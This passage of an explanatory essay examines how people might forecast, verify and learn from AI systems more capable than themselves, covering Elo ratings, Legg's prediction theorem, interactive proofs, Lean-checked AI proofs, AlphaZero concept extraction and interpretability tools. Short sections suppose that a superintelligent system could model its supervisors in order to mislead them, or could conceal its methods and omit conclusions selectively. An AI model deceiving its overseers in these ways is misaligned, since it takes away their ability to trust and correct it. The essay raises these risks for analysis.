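where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 400 points, this is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The formula contains nothing about chess, so a person who had never seen a chessboard could use it.

Broad forecasts can be safer than detailed ones. If two players rated 400 points apart play ten games with no draws, the weaker player has about a 61% chance of winning at least one, but less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning more than half.

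These forecasts depend on future games resembling past ones. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program that almost everyone would have expected to beat him easily. He used a strategy that another program had found by searching for weaknesses in Go programs of that kind. Even a system that is better than all humans on average can have a weakness that doesn't show in its record.

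Outside games, people may have no track record to judge a system by and may not know what it is trying to achieve. Arbital suggests that they could sometimes work out part of its aim from what it builds. If people found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. That guess is reasonable, but people couldn't tell from it whether they would like what the whole machine does.

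### How complex a predictor has to be

Hayek thought that an agent could explain only objects less complex than itself. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved a more exact result about prediction. He considered programs that see the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A program *learns to predict* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence or predictor is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that writes out the sequence or makes the predictor's guesses.

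Legg's theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of at least about *n* bits. "About" covers a fixed number of bits that doesn't depend on *n*. The proof builds a sequence that defeats the predictor:

1. Take any predictor. Ask for its first guess, and write down the opposite symbol.
2. Show it that symbol, ask for its next guess, and again write down the opposite. Continue forever.
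3. The predictor gets every symbol of this sequence wrong, so it never learns to predict it.
4. A program can write the sequence by running the predictor and reversing its guesses. The sequence is therefore at most a few bits more complex than the predictor.
5. If the predictor can learn every sequence of up to *n* bits, this sequence must take more than *n* bits. The predictor must then take at least about *n* bits too.

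For example, a predictor might first guess 0 and afterwards guess that the last symbol will repeat. If each symbol is the opposite of the predictor's guess, the sequence starts with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0, and so on. The result is 101010…, which this predictor always gets wrong even though a child could continue it.

The theorem holds even if the predictor has unlimited time and data. It also holds for predictors that give probabilities, because the program that generates the sequence can always output the symbol to which the predictor gives a lower probability. But Legg proves that a predictor only slightly more complex than *n* bits can learn every sequence with complexity up to *n* bits. The predictor therefore needs to be only about as complex as the most complex sequence it must learn.

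However, the theorem is about a predictor that has to succeed with *every* sequence up to some complexity, and a much simpler predictor can succeed with some very complex ones. Suppose a sequence starts with a million random 0s and 1s and then continues with 0s forever. It takes about a million bits to specify, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right every time after the first million symbols. A slightly cleverer predictor could learn to predict a sequence that repeats a random block of a million symbols forever.

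Like the description-length bounds for conveying an experience, the theorem limits what anyone can guarantee but doesn't settle ordinary cases. People dealing with a superintelligent system wouldn't need to predict every possible system, or even everything that one does. They might only want to know whether a bridge it designed would stay up. They might also accept an occasional wrong prediction, though Legg's definition allows none in the long run.

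The theorem is more worrying if the system is an opponent. The program that defeats the predictor contains a complete copy of it and does the opposite of whatever the copy predicts. A superintelligent system could do something similar if it could model its supervisors in enough detail and had a reason to mislead them.

### Testing an ability one doesn't have

People can sometimes check a claim even when they couldn't have made it themselves. Suppose a man who can't tell red from green has two balls that seem identical to him. His friend says one is red and the other green. To test her, he holds one ball in each hand, puts both hands behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls. He then shows them to her again and asks if he swapped them.

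If she can't see a difference, she has a 50% chance of being right each time and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, he can be almost certain that she isn't guessing, though he has learned nothing about what red or green looks like.

Her answers show that she can tell whether he swapped the balls, but they don't show that she does so by colour. She could be using a scratch on one ball, or she could have noticed that his shoulders move when he swaps them. He could rule out some other explanations by repeating the test in the dark with the balls in her hands, or by asking someone else to swap them behind a screen.

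Computer scientists call an exchange of this kind an *interactive proof*. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. A verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited power. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, which teachers often explain with the two balls, the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

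In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson described a similar test for networks. Two networks have the same structure if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. This can be hard to determine when the networks are large. Suppose a prover claims that two networks have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the prover which network it came from. A powerful enough prover can always answer correctly if the structures are different, but has to guess if they are the same, because the shuffled network could equally have come from either.

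In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier can use an interactive proof to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an enormous amount of time. These problems include working out which side would win many large board games if both played perfectly. A weak player could therefore, in principle, become almost certain that White can force a win but still not know the winning moves.

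These methods work only for exact claims, such as "these two networks differ." The claim "this law would make people's lives better" isn't exact, because people disagree about what would make it true. A superintelligent system might be right about the law and have no way to prove it to them.

### Proofs that nobody has fully read

AI systems now produce mathematical claims faster than mathematicians can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the manuscripts concern 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

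For 42% of the problems, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People had to check the rest. The first errors came to light within about a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs, though Leech and colleagues call this normal for new mathematics. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

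Some manuscripts were also hard to understand. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't follow the paper about one of his favourite problems. Another manuscript proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, found that the result removed some technical difficulties from his own work. But he doubted that anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian account of a Financial Times report. Nobody had yet verified the proof, but if the result is true, Kim could use it without knowing why it is true.

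A larger case followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, and the reader wouldn't understand much at that speed.

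The next day, mathematicians and programmers who work with Lean declared the proof correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had checked:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code runs without errors.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one.
- Several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

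Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using one program to check the output of another isn't circular. A language model works by statistics and can be confidently wrong, while Lean's checker is a small program that applies fixed logical rules. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. Two of the checkers also come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

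Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. The Lean and Mathlib communities said they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas.

The man with the two balls gets no explanation of how his friend tells them apart. Mathematicians, by contrast, have the whole Riemann proof, and anyone with the training can check that a given line follows from earlier ones. In November they didn't understand how the parts fit together, but they may well come to. The number theorist Ana Caraiani pointed out that the proof draws on structures human mathematicians had built, so it isn't entirely foreign to them.

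A machine can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether it is the right statement. This is easier for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had carefully checked its formal statement. Other cases have been less clear, including the solution OpenAI published in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code is probably a correct solution anyway, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

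The physicist Peter Woit makes a more serious objection to OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which describes some of the basic forces in nature. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argues that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which doesn't count as a solution to the official problem unless further properties are also established. If he is right, the public claim could be misleading even if the Lean check is flawless. Someone with no training in the subject couldn't tell this from the code passing.

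### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A person may trust a proof or a chess move without being able to apply the idea behind it to a new case. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) tested whether people could learn such ideas from AlphaZero. This DeepMind program became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

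AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and replies. To find positions likely to involve advanced ideas, the researchers first compared two late versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, and kept positions in which the two chose different moves. By the Elo formula, the stronger version would have an expected score of about 0.61 against the weaker one (the paper gives 0.68).

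For each position, the search produced a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at each step of each line. They then looked for the simplest set of weights that gave the preferred line a higher total than the worse lines. In symbols, they made the weights *v* as small as possible, subject to

*v* · *z*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup>,

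where *z*<sup>+</sup> is the activity in the preferred line and *z*<sup>−</sup> the activity at the same step of a worse one. (In some cases they reversed the inequality, to find things that the preferred line avoided.)

Suppose the activity consisted of only three numbers, which were (4, 7, 2) and then (5, 8, 1) in the preferred line, and (4, 3, 2) and then (5, 2, 1) in a worse one. Only the second number differs between the lines, so it would get all the weight. The layer that the researchers used in the real network has 16,384 numbers. Each set of weights was a candidate concept, meaning something that AlphaZero's play tends to bring about or prevent.

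Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they tested whether each concept could help an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training on a real concept's positions should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

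They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts for not being new enough. To measure novelty, they recorded the network's activity for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between strong humans. A concept counted as new if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

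Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, then tried to solve positions that involved the remaining concepts. The researchers showed them examples of AlphaZero's moves and tested them again on new positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one example, most strong players would use a rook to capture a pawn near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row so its pieces can regroup on the other side of the board.

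The result is encouraging, but the study had only four players. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. The players might also have improved through practice, or through seeing strong moves of any kind. A larger study could show some players examples of a concept and others random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the researchers did when they trained earlier versions of the program.

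The experiment also tested a small and favourable part of what AlphaZero can do. The concepts had already passed a test of whether another player could learn them, and the pupils were among the best chess players in the world. Schut and colleagues report that the concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against human principles. The experiment counts against the view that human minds can't grasp anything beyond present human knowledge, but it can't show which of closure and universality is correct. The grandmasters could see every piece on the board and already knew most of the ideas involved, whereas a superintelligent system might share much less with its pupils.

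### New words for unfamiliar concepts

The grandmasters learned the new concepts from examples, so nobody had to describe the concepts in words. Learning this way would be harder in subjects where examples are less clear than chess positions. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for human concepts that people want to teach to machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. They think a useful new word should be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to convey precise information.

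Researchers taught a language model one new word that let them control the length of its answers and another that made the answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these experiments show that people can teach a machine to respond to a human concept, but not that a person can learn a machine's concept in the same way.

A new word alone would convey very little. If grandmasters called AlphaZero's queen retreat "a tidal move", someone who knew only the name would not know when to play one. The name would become useful once they had studied enough positions to recognise new cases. In this way it would be like the placeholder "seven" in Carey's account of counting, except that no human could correct its misuse until someone had learned the concept. The machine would have to correct people, and they would have to judge whether its corrections were consistent.

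### What a language model can put into words

The limit discussed so far is in the human listener, but the machine may also be unable to report much of what happens inside it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which of its internal states a language model could put into words.

*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes the researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens or "J-lens". At any moment, the activity inside a model is a long list of numbers. The researchers estimate how changing part of this activity would affect what the model goes on to write, on average across many contexts. Suppose that strengthening one pattern makes the word "spider" more likely in hundreds of unrelated texts. When that pattern is active, the model is ready to write "spider", even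 if it is currently writing about something else and never uses the word.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the states they find this way work like the brain's global workspace. A small set of states is available for reporting and deliberate reasoning, while most processing goes on outside it. The comparison is about access, which is easier to test in a model than in a brain because researchers can change the model's internal states directly. Anthropic did the work on its own models and invited outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, to comment, as its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains.

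A tool of this kind could help people understand a system more capable than they are, because they wouldn't have to rely on what it chose to tell them. For example, they could see that it was ready to say "test" while writing about something else, and ask why. But the tool identifies states by their effects on words the model can produce. If a system had a concept that no word or short phrase expressed, the tool might show only loosely related words, or nothing that looked important. Much of the system's processing may also happen in states outside the workspace, just as a person can say whose face they have just recognised but not how they recognised it.

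### From thoughts to experiences

Two minds that work very differently can reach the same mathematical conclusion. An experience is harder to share because even a complete description may not convey what it is like, as the thought experiment about Mary suggests.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that minds much more capable than ours could have experiences that humans can't imagine. He wrote mainly about enhanced humans, but the idea also applies to machines if they can have experiences. In "Transhumanist Values" (2005), he compares people to chimpanzees, which don't have the brains to understand what it is like to be human. His reasoning is roughly as follows:

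1. The experiences a creature can have depend on how its brain works.
2. Human brains are only one small part of the range of possible minds.
3. There are therefore probably many possible experiences that no human brain can produce.
4. People imagine experiences with the brains they have, so they can't imagine these.

In "Letter from Utopia" (2008), Bostrom imagines a being far more capable than humans writing to a present-day person. The being calls itself happy but warns that the word was made for human feelings, and that its own feelings are as far beyond those as its thoughts are beyond human thoughts.

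The second and third premises are plausible, since even other animals seem to have senses that humans lack. But we can't infer from them how different the new experiences would be. A richer mind might have more intense joy, or attend to a whole orchestra as easily as a person attends to one violin. People could roughly imagine such states by extending what they know. If the experiences varied along new dimensions, as the extra colours seen by a person with four types of cone might, people could learn only how the experiences were structured.

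A more basic doubt about machines is whether they have any experiences at all. A functionalist could accept that a machine feels pain if it has a state that plays the whole role of pain. Supporters of integrated information theory generally think that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, however clever its program, because of how its parts are connected. The discovery of a workspace in a language model doesn't settle this disagreement. Hugging Face's *J-Space* notes that the result shows neither that Claude has experiences nor that it doesn't.

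The test with the two balls can't settle it either. A simple sensor connected to a speaker could say "swapped" or "not swapped" correctly 20 times in a row, and few people would think that it sees red. The man learns from the test that his friend can detect a difference. He believes that the difference also looks like something to her because he already knew she was a human being much like him. People testing a superintelligent system wouldn't have that reason to believe that it felt anything when it answered.

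### What checking would leave out

If a superintelligent system gave people a million conclusions, each with a machine-checkable proof, they would know that every conclusion was true, but not necessarily how the system had reached it. The Navier–Stokes case already shows how this can happen, since the proof in the code can differ from the one in the paper. A system might find a result by a method no human could follow, then produce a separate, longer proof for people to check.

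People might also not know why the system chose these million conclusions and left out others. A sales brochure can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true, and checking each sentence won't reveal what is missing. To notice an omission, a reader has to know something about the subject or ask the right question, and that gets harder as the gap between the reader's knowledge and the writer's grows.

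The system might add that it had enjoyed finding the proofs. No proof checker could confirm this, so people would have to judge the claim by what they knew about how the system worked and why it might say such a thing. Even if they had good reason to believe it, they would not know what the enjoyment was like.
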